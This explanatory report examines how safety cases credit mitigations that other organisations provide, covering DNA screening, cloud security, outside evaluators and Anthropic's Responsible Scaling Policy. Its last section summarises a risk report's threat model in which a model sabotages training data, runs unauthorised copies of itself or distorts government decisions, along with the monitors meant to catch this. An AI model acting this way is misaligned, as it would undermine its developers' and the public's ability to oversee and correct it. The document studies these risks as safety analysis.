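The first two rows are identical, so they don't distinguish a contracted mitigation from one that is only hoped for. The report also needs the third row, the evidence for it, and the date from which each risk figure applies. A reader can then work out the fourth row.

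Starting the summary with the present risk, and comparing that figure with the limit, makes it harder to approve the route by accident. If the summary begins with "1 in 10,000 once the radar is installed", busy readers will remember the figure and forget that it depends on the radar.

Reporting the risk for every combination of uncommitted measures soon becomes impractical, since two measures give four combinations and ten give 1,024. The author can report the risk with none of the measures and with all of them, then add the most important cases in between, such as losing every measure that depends on one budget.

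### Backup claims

The examples so far have treated the risk without the measure as fixed, but the operator can often reduce it. That is the practical value of what Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, calls "backup claims", which are weaker statements that would still hold if the main claim turned out to be false.

Strigini's example is a newly certified airliner. Suppose 90% of new models have at most a 1 in 10 million chance of an accident per flight, but the other 10% have a 1 in 100 chance. Someone who boards a new model with no other information accepts a risk of up to about 1 in 1,000. Now suppose the manufacturer can also show that, even if its main claim of 1 in 10 million is wrong, the chance is at most 1 in 10,000. If that backup claim is certain, the risk falls to about 1 in 100,000, although the main claim is no more likely to be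 true than before.

With no backup, doubt about the main claim can matter more than the claim itself. In conference slides, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) consider a system with an advertised failure rate of one in a million and 90% confidence in that figure. If nothing limits how bad the system could be when the claim is false, the upper bound on the chance of failure is about 1 in 10.

Strigini notes that regulators like to see this extra material. He thinks they are right, because the main claim is never certain; if it were, the material would be superfluous. *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2025) adds that evidence for even a modest level of safety can improve the bound in early operation.

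*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) contrasts the claim that an AI system poses no cyber risk with the weaker claim that the chance of harm above a stated size is below some percentage. The evidence may justify more confidence in the weaker claim. A safety case can include it as a backup to the stronger one, so that readers can see what remains if the stronger claim fails.

For the ferry, the main claim is that the risk is 1 in 10,000 with the radar. A backup claim might be that the ferry will sail only in daylight and good visibility if it doesn't have the radar, which the company's engineers think would cut the risk from 10 to 3 in 10,000. With p still at 0.6, the expected risk becomes 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3, or 1.8 in 10,000. This brings the average under the limit without any new promise from the port authority.

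The backup claim must not depend on anything the main claim depends on. If captains rely on the port authority's weather station to know that visibility is good, and the budget cut that cancels the radar also closes the station, both claims fail.

Doubts about a missing measure also differ from Strigini's doubts, which concern hidden faults. A long run without accidents or surprises is evidence that there are no hidden faults, and Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) developed the method for updating the bound as that evidence accumulates in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. After a while, a backup claim about hidden faults is no longer useful. But safe sailing is no evidence that the port authority will buy a radar, so the backup has to remain in force until the radar works.

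Although the average risk is 1.8 in 10,000, passengers would face a risk of 3 in 10,000 until the radar arrived, which is still above the limit of 2. The company needs a stronger restriction, such as fewer crossings or a lower speed in the shipping lane. If that brought the risk without the radar down to 2 in 10,000, the route could open whatever the value of p.

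## Which mitigations do AI developers need others to provide?

AI developers depend on other organisations for at least six kinds of mitigation. A developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, but it cannot check DNA orders, install patches on a hospital's computers or stock vaccines. As of December 2026, contracts cover some of these mitigations and the law requires a few, but many are voluntary, incomplete or only proposed.

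| What the developer needs | Who has to provide it | How firm it is | What the developer can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure computers for its models | Cloud companies and chip makers | Private contracts | Encrypt its models and restrict who can copy them |
| Patches for software flaws | Software maintainers, and the users who install the patches | Varies from one program to the next | Find and report flaws, and hold back a release |
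| Safeguards where a model is in use | Business customers | Contract terms | Monitor use and suspend accounts |
| Screening of DNA orders | DNA-synthesis companies and their regulators | Voluntary for many orders, with a partial US requirement on the way | Block dangerous biological requests |
| Detection, emergency response and regulation | Governments | A few laws and several declarations | Share warnings and advice |
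| Independent checks | Outside evaluators | Signed agreements with limits on scope and access | Test its own models and open its doors |

### Cloud and chip suppliers

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Many developers rent computers from cloud companies, so the security of the weights depends partly on those companies' buildings, staff and hardware.

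The developer can encrypt stored weights and require two people to approve any copy, but it cannot vet a cloud company's guards or inspect the built-in software of every chip. Some chips can keep data encrypted in memory during processing, but the chip maker has to design that feature and the cloud company has to offer it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the company's own plans beside industry-wide recommendations that it cannot commit to following alone. For AI that can automate the work of top research teams, it recommends that the industry have security at roughly the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a US research organisation. That level should stop most routine operations by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic's own plan for the same stage includes completing ambitious security research projects. The research might lead to the recommended level, but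 a safety case author cannot claim that level until somebody has tested the whole system, including the supplier's part.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. The developer has this duty even if a cloud company owns the building, much as a railway remains responsible for risks from its suppliers. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the contract lets the developer audit the cloud company, and how quickly the cloud company must report a break-in.

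Public promises add little to these contracts. On 29 September 2026, six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls for advanced AI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the head of the chip maker Nvidia signed. The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended but did not sign. Even Nvidia's signature doesn't commit it to any particular chip feature, because the accord covers controls on AI models.

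### Software maintainers

A model that is good at programming can find security flaws in other people's software. If its AI developer releases it widely before anyone has fixed those flaws, attackers can use it to find them. One way to give defenders a head start is to let them use the model first. In April 2026, instead of releasing Claude Mythos Preview generally, Anthropic gave it to a limited group of companies and open-source maintainers to look for flaws.

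After someone finds a software flaw, the maintainer has to write and test a patch, and then every organisation that uses the software has to install it. In March 2017 Microsoft published a patch for a Windows flaw. Two months later the WannaCry attack spread through computers that still lacked the patch and disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. A safety case that relies on patching should therefore count a patch only where organisations have installed it.

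Developers can fix security flaws much more easily in software they own. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI could change itself. If the flaws had been in a program maintained by two volunteers, OpenAI could have reported them, offered a tested fix or paid for the work, but the volunteers would still have had to accept the change.

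A developer controls its own release date, so it could, for example, wait to release a model until the operators of named hospital and power systems confirm that they have installed certain patches. The condition has to name the systems because the developer can't wait for every computer in the world to be patched. The delay helps less if a rival releases an equally capable model in the meantime.

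### Business customers

When a customer such as a bank or software company builds a service on an AI model, the model's developer may not know who uses the service. The customer decides whether to check users' identities, what the model may access and when a person must approve an action, and it pays for these safeguards. The developer can require them by contract, watch for suspicious use and close accounts, but it usually cannot see how well the customer runs its checks.

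Some arrangements make developers rely more on their customers. Anthropic exempts certain trusted users from the automatic filters that block dangerous requests. If a laboratory has such an exemption, preventing misuse depends heavily on who can log in to its account. If a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, it can no longer cut off users by closing their accounts, and users can remove many of the safeguards.

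Developers need to check that customers follow their contract terms, and can do so by auditing a sample. Suppose 500 customers have promised to verify their users, and the developer audits 50 of them and finds that five don't. The best estimate is that 10% of customers break the promise, but the true share could plausibly be between about 3% and 22%. Malicious users may also seek out the customers that don't verify their users, so a safety case cannot assume that misuse falls by 90% if 90% of customers keep the promise.

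### DNA-synthesis companies

A developer's safety case might claim that biological misuse of its model is unlikely because DNA-synthesis companies screen their orders. These companies make genetic material to order for laboratories. Screening means checking both the customer and the requested sequence.

#### Who screens, and who has to

Much screening is voluntary. In the mid-2000s, private groups developed screening software for companies to use voluntarily (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). Members of an industry consortium now follow a common screening procedure. Gammack, who heads a DNA company, calls the arrangement "largely an honor system" in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it may win business from one that doesn't.

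The US government has attached conditions to its research money. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes an earlier version, which required recipients of federal life-science funding to buy only from suppliers that followed its rules. On 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline in a presidential order, the White House replaced it with a stricter policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the main terms:

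- Federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers.
- Those suppliers must screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years.
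- The policy takes effect in phases and comes into full force in October 2027.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. A supplier that serves both customers the policy covers and customers it does not may choose to screen everyone, but NTI points out that nothing requires it to.

Part of the policy is itself an unfunded mitigation. NIST must write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the screening software, all "subject to the availability of funding". *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a summary of reporting by the journal *Science*, describes the money as insufficient and quotes the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy's doubts about whether NIST will get it. Official guidance has been late before. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) noted on 2 October that guidance for a screening standard due on 13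 October had still not appeared.

Two bills in Congress could widen the requirement. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* explains that S. 3741 would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make DNA suppliers screen their orders and customers. The other bill, H.R. 10197, is in the House. NTI wants Congress to combine them and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse and must be reintroduced.

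#### What happens abroad

The US policy applies only in the United States, as the biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall points out in 王's summary. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. The European Commission has included screening in proposed biotechnology legislation, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026).

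Hopkins argues that American rules could spread without a treaty because foreign suppliers want American customers. This may well happen, but a supplier that sells only in its home market would not have that incentive to change.

#### What the claim is worth if screening stays voluntary

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) gives the goals of Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biological security. By 2030, Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those passed the tests, 72% of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order.

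For a customer who picks one supplier at random, screening would therefore leave 28% of the original risk. That is a useful reduction, but the figures are goals for 2030, and a malicious customer may choose suppliers deliberately or keep trying after a refusal. Monrad and colleagues also want to keep it hard to tell which suppliers might let an order through. Voluntary screening deserves some credit for stopping people who are easily discouraged, but very little for stopping persistent ones.

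The claim has two further problems. Gronvall warns that screening covers only one way to obtain a dangerous pathogen. Gammack warns that AI design tools may make current screening less effective. If so, the hazard in the safety case could weaken the mitigation meant to control it.

The developer could accurately make a more modest claim: "Many suppliers screen voluntarily, and from October 2027 federally funded US researchers must buy from suppliers that do." But this doesn't show that misuse is unlikely. The developer needs its own evidence for that, such as tests of how well its filters block dangerous requests.

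Developers have at least asked for a stronger version of this mitigation. In June 2026, researchers, security experts and former officials called for mandatory screening in a letter that GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reproduces. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signatories, along with leaders of DNA companies. The letter is evidence that those companies want mandatory screening, but only legislators can impose it.

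### Governments

Only governments can run national disease surveillance, direct an emergency response or make rules that bind every developer, though companies can help them prepare. For AI that could help a skilled team develop new biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying threats, write recommendations for early detection and response, and share them with policymakers. Anthropic could do all of this without any government buying monitoring equipment, so a safety case can record the advice as delivered while the detection system remains unfunded.

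Government measures also differ greatly in legal force:

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Law, applying since August 2025 | Makes developers of the most capable models assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Law, in force since January 2026 | Makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state |
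| US DNA screening policy | Executive policy, in phases until October 2027 | Restricts where federally funded researchers buy DNA |
| S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Bills | Would extend DNA screening beyond federally funded research |
| White House Accord | Voluntary agreement | Commits six companies to internal controls and outside evaluation |
| Paris Call | Declaration | Commits governments and companies to cooperate on testing and incident alerts |
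| UN framework | Request to member states | Would set a common approach to managing AI risks |

The two laws at the top mostly place duties on developers. Incident reports may help officials notice a problem sooner, but neither law provides more hospital beds or vaccines.

The White House Accord has four layers: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside evaluator and a committee of the company's board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't set up a common auditor or testing method. The accord is not legally enforceable, though the signatories accept that its measures could later become law.

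The Paris Call came out of a meeting French President Emmanuel Macron held on 9 November 2026. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) lists its main commitments. Developers will publish the known risks of their systems, let qualified independent experts evaluate them and create ways to shut them down. Governments will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm and open confidential channels for whistleblowers. Both will strengthen early warnings about serious incidents.

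Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency's announcement gives no timetable and no penalties. Two weeks later, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. He also argued that companies should have to accept the text's principles before they can sell in a market. If governments adopted that requirement, the text would have real force. For now, a safety case could cite a specific warning system that a signatory has built, but not the signature alone.

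On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to agree a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that he made the request at a summit in Barbados. In his closing statement, he asked states only to begin discussions.

The one-year deadline comes from Guterres, who cannot bind the governments that would have to meet it and leaves office at the end of December. He said he would recommend the issue to his successor. Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework* describes international regulation as unlikely while the United States and China compete for the lead in AI. A safety case should give the framework no credit until governments have at least agreed on a text and on who will enforce it.

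### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator provides evidence about whether the developer's safeguards work. This evidence can support a claim in the safety case, but it reduces the risk only if the developer acts on it.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had company computers, office space and access to internal systems much like that of its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' design. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that it defined in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado*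 (2026).

Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological part of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. A safety case that cites both reviews should state this difference, because a reader cannot tell whether SecureBio would have published the same favourable report if it had not needed approval.

METR's funding also appears more independent than that of some other evaluators. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR takes no funding from AI companies. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. By contrast, Faculty, one of Anthropic's evaluators, is the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together.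 A reviewer should know about this relationship, though it doesn't make Faculty's findings wrong.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged employee-like access for outside evaluators in September. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
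|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward | One training run, with a second assessment still under discussion |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on models that only OpenAI uses |
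| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Critics say this falls well short of Altman's pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, said that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. thezvi points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for these assessments, that evaluators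 can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

The projects are still worth having because METR may find failures in the training run that OpenAI's own tests missed. But a safety case that gave full credit for employee-like access in September would have needed revising in November, because the access turned out to be weaker than promised. For example, the case should now name the training run METR examined instead of stating that independent experts have assessed OpenAI's models.

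These arrangements also depend on the companies' continued consent. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that there are no agreed standards or legislation for independent reviews and that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their reviewers. As recently as 5 October, both were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people familiar with the talks. Anthropic disputed that this was true of all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve whole reports. An author who relies on future reviews should say when the current agreement ends and what the developer will do if nobody renews it.

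### Shared defences and shifted responsibility

The case for society-wide defences is strong because one developer's safeguards protect people only from its own models. Anthropic argues that the overall risk depends on what many developers do, and that a careful company could pause while others carry on with weaker protections. DNA screening can stop a dangerous order no matter which AI model the customer used, if any. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural epidemic.

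A developer may cite these defences to pass on the cost and the blame for a risk it helped create. DNA companies pay to screen orders and taxpayers pay for vaccines, while the developer earns money from the model. Some critics also doubt the motives of AI executives who support DNA rules. Improve the News' *AI CEOs Back DNA Rules to Limit AI-Aided Bioweapons Risk* reports both the view that such rules are a simple fix and the suspicion that large AI companies want to crush competition. The rules could reduce the risk even if the suspicion is right, so the executives' motives are not a good reason to reject them.

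Shifted responsibility is a more serious problem when each side relies on the other. Suppose an AI developer's filters stop 90% of dangerous attempts and a DNA company's screening independently stops 90% of the rest. Then 1% get through. Now suppose each company cites the other's safeguard as a reason to spend less on its own, and both fall to 50%. A quarter of the attempts get through, 25 times as many as before, although each safety case still describes two layers of protection. (The figures are invented.)

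A developer can avoid this by campaigning for shared defences, and even paying for them, without weakening its own. A reviewer can check by asking the developer which safeguards it would strengthen if DNA screening stopped tomorrow. If the developer names one, the reviewer should ask why it hasn't strengthened that safeguard already, since much of the screening is voluntary and could stop without the developer's consent.

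## How do AI companies' safety frameworks count mitigations they do not control?

A safety framework is an AI developer's statement of which dangers it tests for and what safeguards it will apply as its models improve. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind base their frameworks mainly on safeguards they run themselves. But a developer can also count on outsiders, such as a customer who would notice a model misbehaving, or argue that competitors' models are already so dangerous that one more adds little risk.

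Anthropic has published a detailed policy and two long reports that apply it, so outsiders can compare its rules with the mitigations it counted.

### What Anthropic plans and what it recommends

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, sets out capability thresholds, each with a plan for the company and a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans whatever its competitors do, but does not expect to follow the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

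The gap between Anthropic's plans and its recommendations varies. For help with known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation continuously. The gap is much wider for AI that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers, or double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic recommends that a developer of such AI make a strong argument that even users backed by the most capable states would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is a list of projects, including security research, complete logs of AI development and better testing of its safeguards, and it says it cannot guarantee how safe such advanced AI would be. A safety case author who cites the recommendation as a promise is counting a mitigation that Anthropic has not committed to.

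Anthropic tracks its plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as public targets, not hard commitments. One goal was to build a method for finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) that performed at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives a target date of 1 January 2027, the company's "moderate confidence" of meeting it and the test for success. Anthropic completed the work on 6 October, after comparing its automated system with bounties it had run between April and September.

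That record is in some ways more useful than the FAA's worksheet, which has no entry for a delivery date. But the published goal doesn't include a budget, and Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal.

Some goals are also easier to meet than they seem. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its goal of launching "moonshot" security research, and replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects (Anthropic, 2026). A safety case could record the launch without counting it as a mitigation.

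### Measures in place and measures planned "shortly"

Anthropic applies the policy in Risk Reports, its closest equivalent to a company-wide safety case, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report describes the situation on a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. For each model, the company must list the mitigations it had implemented by that date and discuss how effective they are. Longer-term plans belong in a separate discussion, so on this point the policy follows the strict rule of giving no credit until a measure is in place.

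A looser clause covers mitigations that Anthropic has in place or "plan[s] to implement shortly". Anthropic can either keep its practices in line with what it described or track and report noteworthy departures. It should also make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. The policy does not define "shortly", require a delivery date or require Anthropic to withdraw a model if the measure never arrives.

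News of a dropped measure can take months to come out. Anthropic's August 2026 report appeared on 14 August and covered events up to 15 July. If Anthropic had abandoned a planned safeguard on 16 July, it could have waited to disclose this until the next report, which might not appear until mid-February, seven months after the decision. Under the FAA's rules, by contrast, managers must sign again before a change can go ahead without an approved measure.

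A company may also never have to carry out a planned measure, because it can change the threshold that triggers it. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The August report then concluded that Anthropic's models might give relevant attackers significant help but did not meet the new threshold. Anthropic said the revised threshold better matches the threat it is worried about. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) thought the new wording described a reasonable main scenario but worried that it left out other routes to a weapon.

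Anthropic's policy has no specific rule for mitigations controlled by outsiders. It defines the remaining risk as what is left after accounting for Anthropic's own mitigations, and it has a general heading for other considerations relevant to the analysis. An author could list DNA screening under that heading without saying who had agreed to provide it.

### The promise that Anthropic dropped

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy were stricter. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company has implemented measures that keep the risk "below acceptable levels".

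A footnote made an exception to that promise. Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, made this kind of reasoning central.

Anthropic (2026) explained that its old promise had depended on help it did not receive. The company had introduced its existing safeguards alone and at reasonable cost, but had expected that stronger ones might be impossible without other companies and governments. It had hoped that governments would see the danger by the time it needed them, but they acted slowly. Tests also did not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act. RAND had concluded that the protection needed for the highest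 of its five security levels was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

The old policy therefore relied on third-party help that no one had committed to provide, but it required Anthropic to pause if the help did not arrive. The new policy makes the pause optional. Anthropic says it remains free to stop development in any circumstances and would strongly consider doing so to make its models safer.

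PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change by arguing that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it had made the original commitments, also argued for the new version. He thinks the specific commitments were a mistake and that aspirational goals work better. His argument has some merit, because a company that could not meet its own standard might have quietly weakened the definition of compliance. Anthropic says it considered defining its higher safety levels so that they were easy to reach, but rejected the idea as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

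The most serious criticism concerns the people who had relied on the promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi credits the company with admitting the change in advance but argues that Anthropic broke promises in a way that makes future trust harder, including between AI companies and governments. A follow-up calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". It also points out that publishing the two lists side by side is awkward for the company. If the industry recommendations describe what it would take to keep the risk low, a company that does less is, by its own account, not doing enough.

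This criticism shows that outsiders should put little weight on a voluntary framework, but not that the new policy is more dangerous than the old one, because a promise that Anthropic would have broken under pressure offered little protection. If a government had delayed regulation in 2025 because it expected Anthropic to stop if its safeguards were inadequate, the government would have lost that mitigation when the company edited its policy. Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps oversee the company. Changes can take effect the day Anthropic publishes them, so anyone who relies on the policy may get no notice.

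### Commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic kept some promises to delay, but they apply only in certain competitive situations. An appendix to the policy sets out three:

| Situation | What Anthropic needs evidence of | What it commits to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | No competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it keeps a significant lead |
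| Competitors are well protected | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their protection, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is a significant improvement, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

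A model is "highly capable" if it has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic judged in its August report that its models had not crossed it, so the first two commitments did not yet apply.

The table leaves out what may be the most likely situation. If Anthropic and two competitors all have highly capable models, and one competitor has poor safeguards, neither commitment applies. The first doesn't apply because Anthropic isn't ahead, and the second doesn't because it requires all the competitors to be well protected. A single careless company is therefore enough to release Anthropic from any duty to delay, and the fear of careless companies was the reason for rewriting the policy.

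Uncertainty also leaves the developer free to proceed. The first two commitments require clear or strong evidence about what competitors are doing, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. In a safety case, by contrast, the author bears the burden of proof.

The second commitment could still do some good. If all the leading developers adopted it and let outsiders verify their safeguards, none could use the others as an excuse. But each company might wait for the others to provide the evidence first.

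### Marginal risk

Anthropic uses the term "marginal risk analysis" for an argument that its own systems add relatively little risk, given the risks that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose. This argument has very different effects on the public from one that takes credit for someone else's mitigation, though the two can look alike because both use facts about other organisations to justify a lower risk figure.

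Suppose that companies A and B each have a model that could help someone carry out a biological attack. (The figures are invented.) An attacker needs only one of them, so adding the second makes little difference:

| Models available | Expected attacks per 10,000 years |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Only A's | 20 |
| Only B's | 20 |
| Both | 21 |

Company A can truthfully say that its model adds only 1 attack per 10,000 years, because there would be 21 attacks with it and 20 without it. Company B can say the same about its model. But if both companies withdrew their models, none of the 21 attacks would happen. The two companies' figures add up to 2, so neither figure includes the other 19 attacks.

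Now suppose that DNA-synthesis companies start screening their orders and stop half of the attacks, so the total falls from 21 to 10.5. If the screening works, an AI company that counts it is describing a real improvement in public safety, unlike a company that points to the danger from a competitor's weak safeguards.

The incentives also differ. A developer that relies on DNA screening has a reason to want better screening and might campaign or pay for it, whereas a developer's marginal risk argument is stronger when its competitors' safeguards are worse.

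Marginal reasoning is still a legitimate way to work out what would change if this company stopped. National Highways could reasonably consider that drivers who left a smart motorway might move to a more dangerous road. If company A withdrew its model and B kept selling, there would be only 1 fewer attack, and the public would lose the benefits of A's model. The weak point is the word "unavoidably", because the 20 attacks are avoidable if B would also stop once A did, or if a regulator could stop both. In either case, A should not treat them as part of the background.

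Anthropic partly guards against this by also reporting "absolute" risk, which its February *Risk Report* (2026) defines as the risk the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. If A and B have identical models and safeguards, each would have to report an absolute risk of 21 alongside its marginal risk of 1.

The policy also requires extra steps if the company concludes that the industry-wide absolute risk is high and justifies going ahead partly on marginal grounds. The Risk Report must then:

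- compare Anthropic's capabilities and safeguards with its competitors';
- explain how the comparison affected the assessment;
- describe the benefits, if any, of keeping its models or developing more powerful ones;
- list what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also explicitly approve it.

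This is a sensible safeguard, but the two officials have a lot of influence over whether it applies. They approve the assessment of the risk level, and the Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy. The board and the trust receive every report, and at least 200 employees see an unredacted copy, so others could object. The safeguard has probably not applied so far, because both 2026 reports put the main risks at low or very low.

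### How the February report counted outside defences

The February report shows what Anthropic does with measures that it does not control or has not yet built. It examines eight ways in which its most capable model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, might sabotage an organisation that used it. For each one, the company lists the factors that make a catastrophe unlikely and labels them strong, moderate or weak. Several of those factors depend on other organisations or on the future:

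| What the model might do | Measure counted | Who would provide it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt the training data of later models | Better tests and monitoring of those models | Anthropic, later | Weak |
| Run an unauthorised copy of itself at Anthropic | Safeguards that nobody has planned yet | Anthropic, later | Part of a factor rated weak |
| Sabotage research at another AI developer | Staff there would notice | The other developer | Moderate |
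| Sabotage research at another AI developer | Terms of service forbid using Claude to build competing models | Customers who obey the terms | Weak |
| Distort decisions in a major government | Officials would notice | The government | Weak |
| Distort decisions in a major government | Governments use AI cautiously | The government | Moderate |

The labels give partial credit without numbers. They are easier to defend than an invented percentage, but a reader cannot tell how much a factor labeled "moderate" reduces the risk, or how several factors combine.

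Anthropic counted safeguards that nobody has planned. They have no owner, budget or date, so counting them seems to break every rule for planned mitigations, but the reasoning is plausible. An unauthorised copy of a model would have to stay hidden for a long time to do serious damage, and Anthropic would very probably add some new protection during that time. The company gave this little weight, and its conclusion does not depend on any particular safeguard. Still, a reviewer could not check the claim, and the argument would have been cleaner without it.

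The "moderate" label for other developers is harder to justify. Anthropic admits that it is far less able to monitor its models at other organisations than at its own offices, but it expects operators there to have a fairly good chance of noticing steps towards a catastrophe, either in the model's written reasoning or because the model acted clumsily. It says almost the same about governments but labels that factor "weak", without explaining the difference. The reason may be that staff at an AI company are better at spotting a misbehaving model. The public text cites no agreement with operators at other developers and no test of their monitoring, although Anthropic redacted some of the passage on those developers.

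This evidence is thin by the standards for outside responders. Other developers would presumably want to stop a model from sabotaging their research, much as the NRC presumed that county officials would want to protect residents. But wanting to stop sabotage does not show that the developers have monitoring good enough to catch it.

A reviewer can disregard the outside defences and see what remains. For governments, the conclusion largely holds, because Anthropic relies mainly on its finding that the model has no consistent tendency towards sabotage, which it considers "largely sufficient" to rule out the risk. For other developers, disregarding the operators' monitoring leaves one moderate factor, the model's lack of any such tendency, and one weak factor, the terms of service. Anthropic says privacy limits how well it can enforce those terms. The conclusion might still be right, but it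 would depend mostly on Anthropic's tests of its own model.

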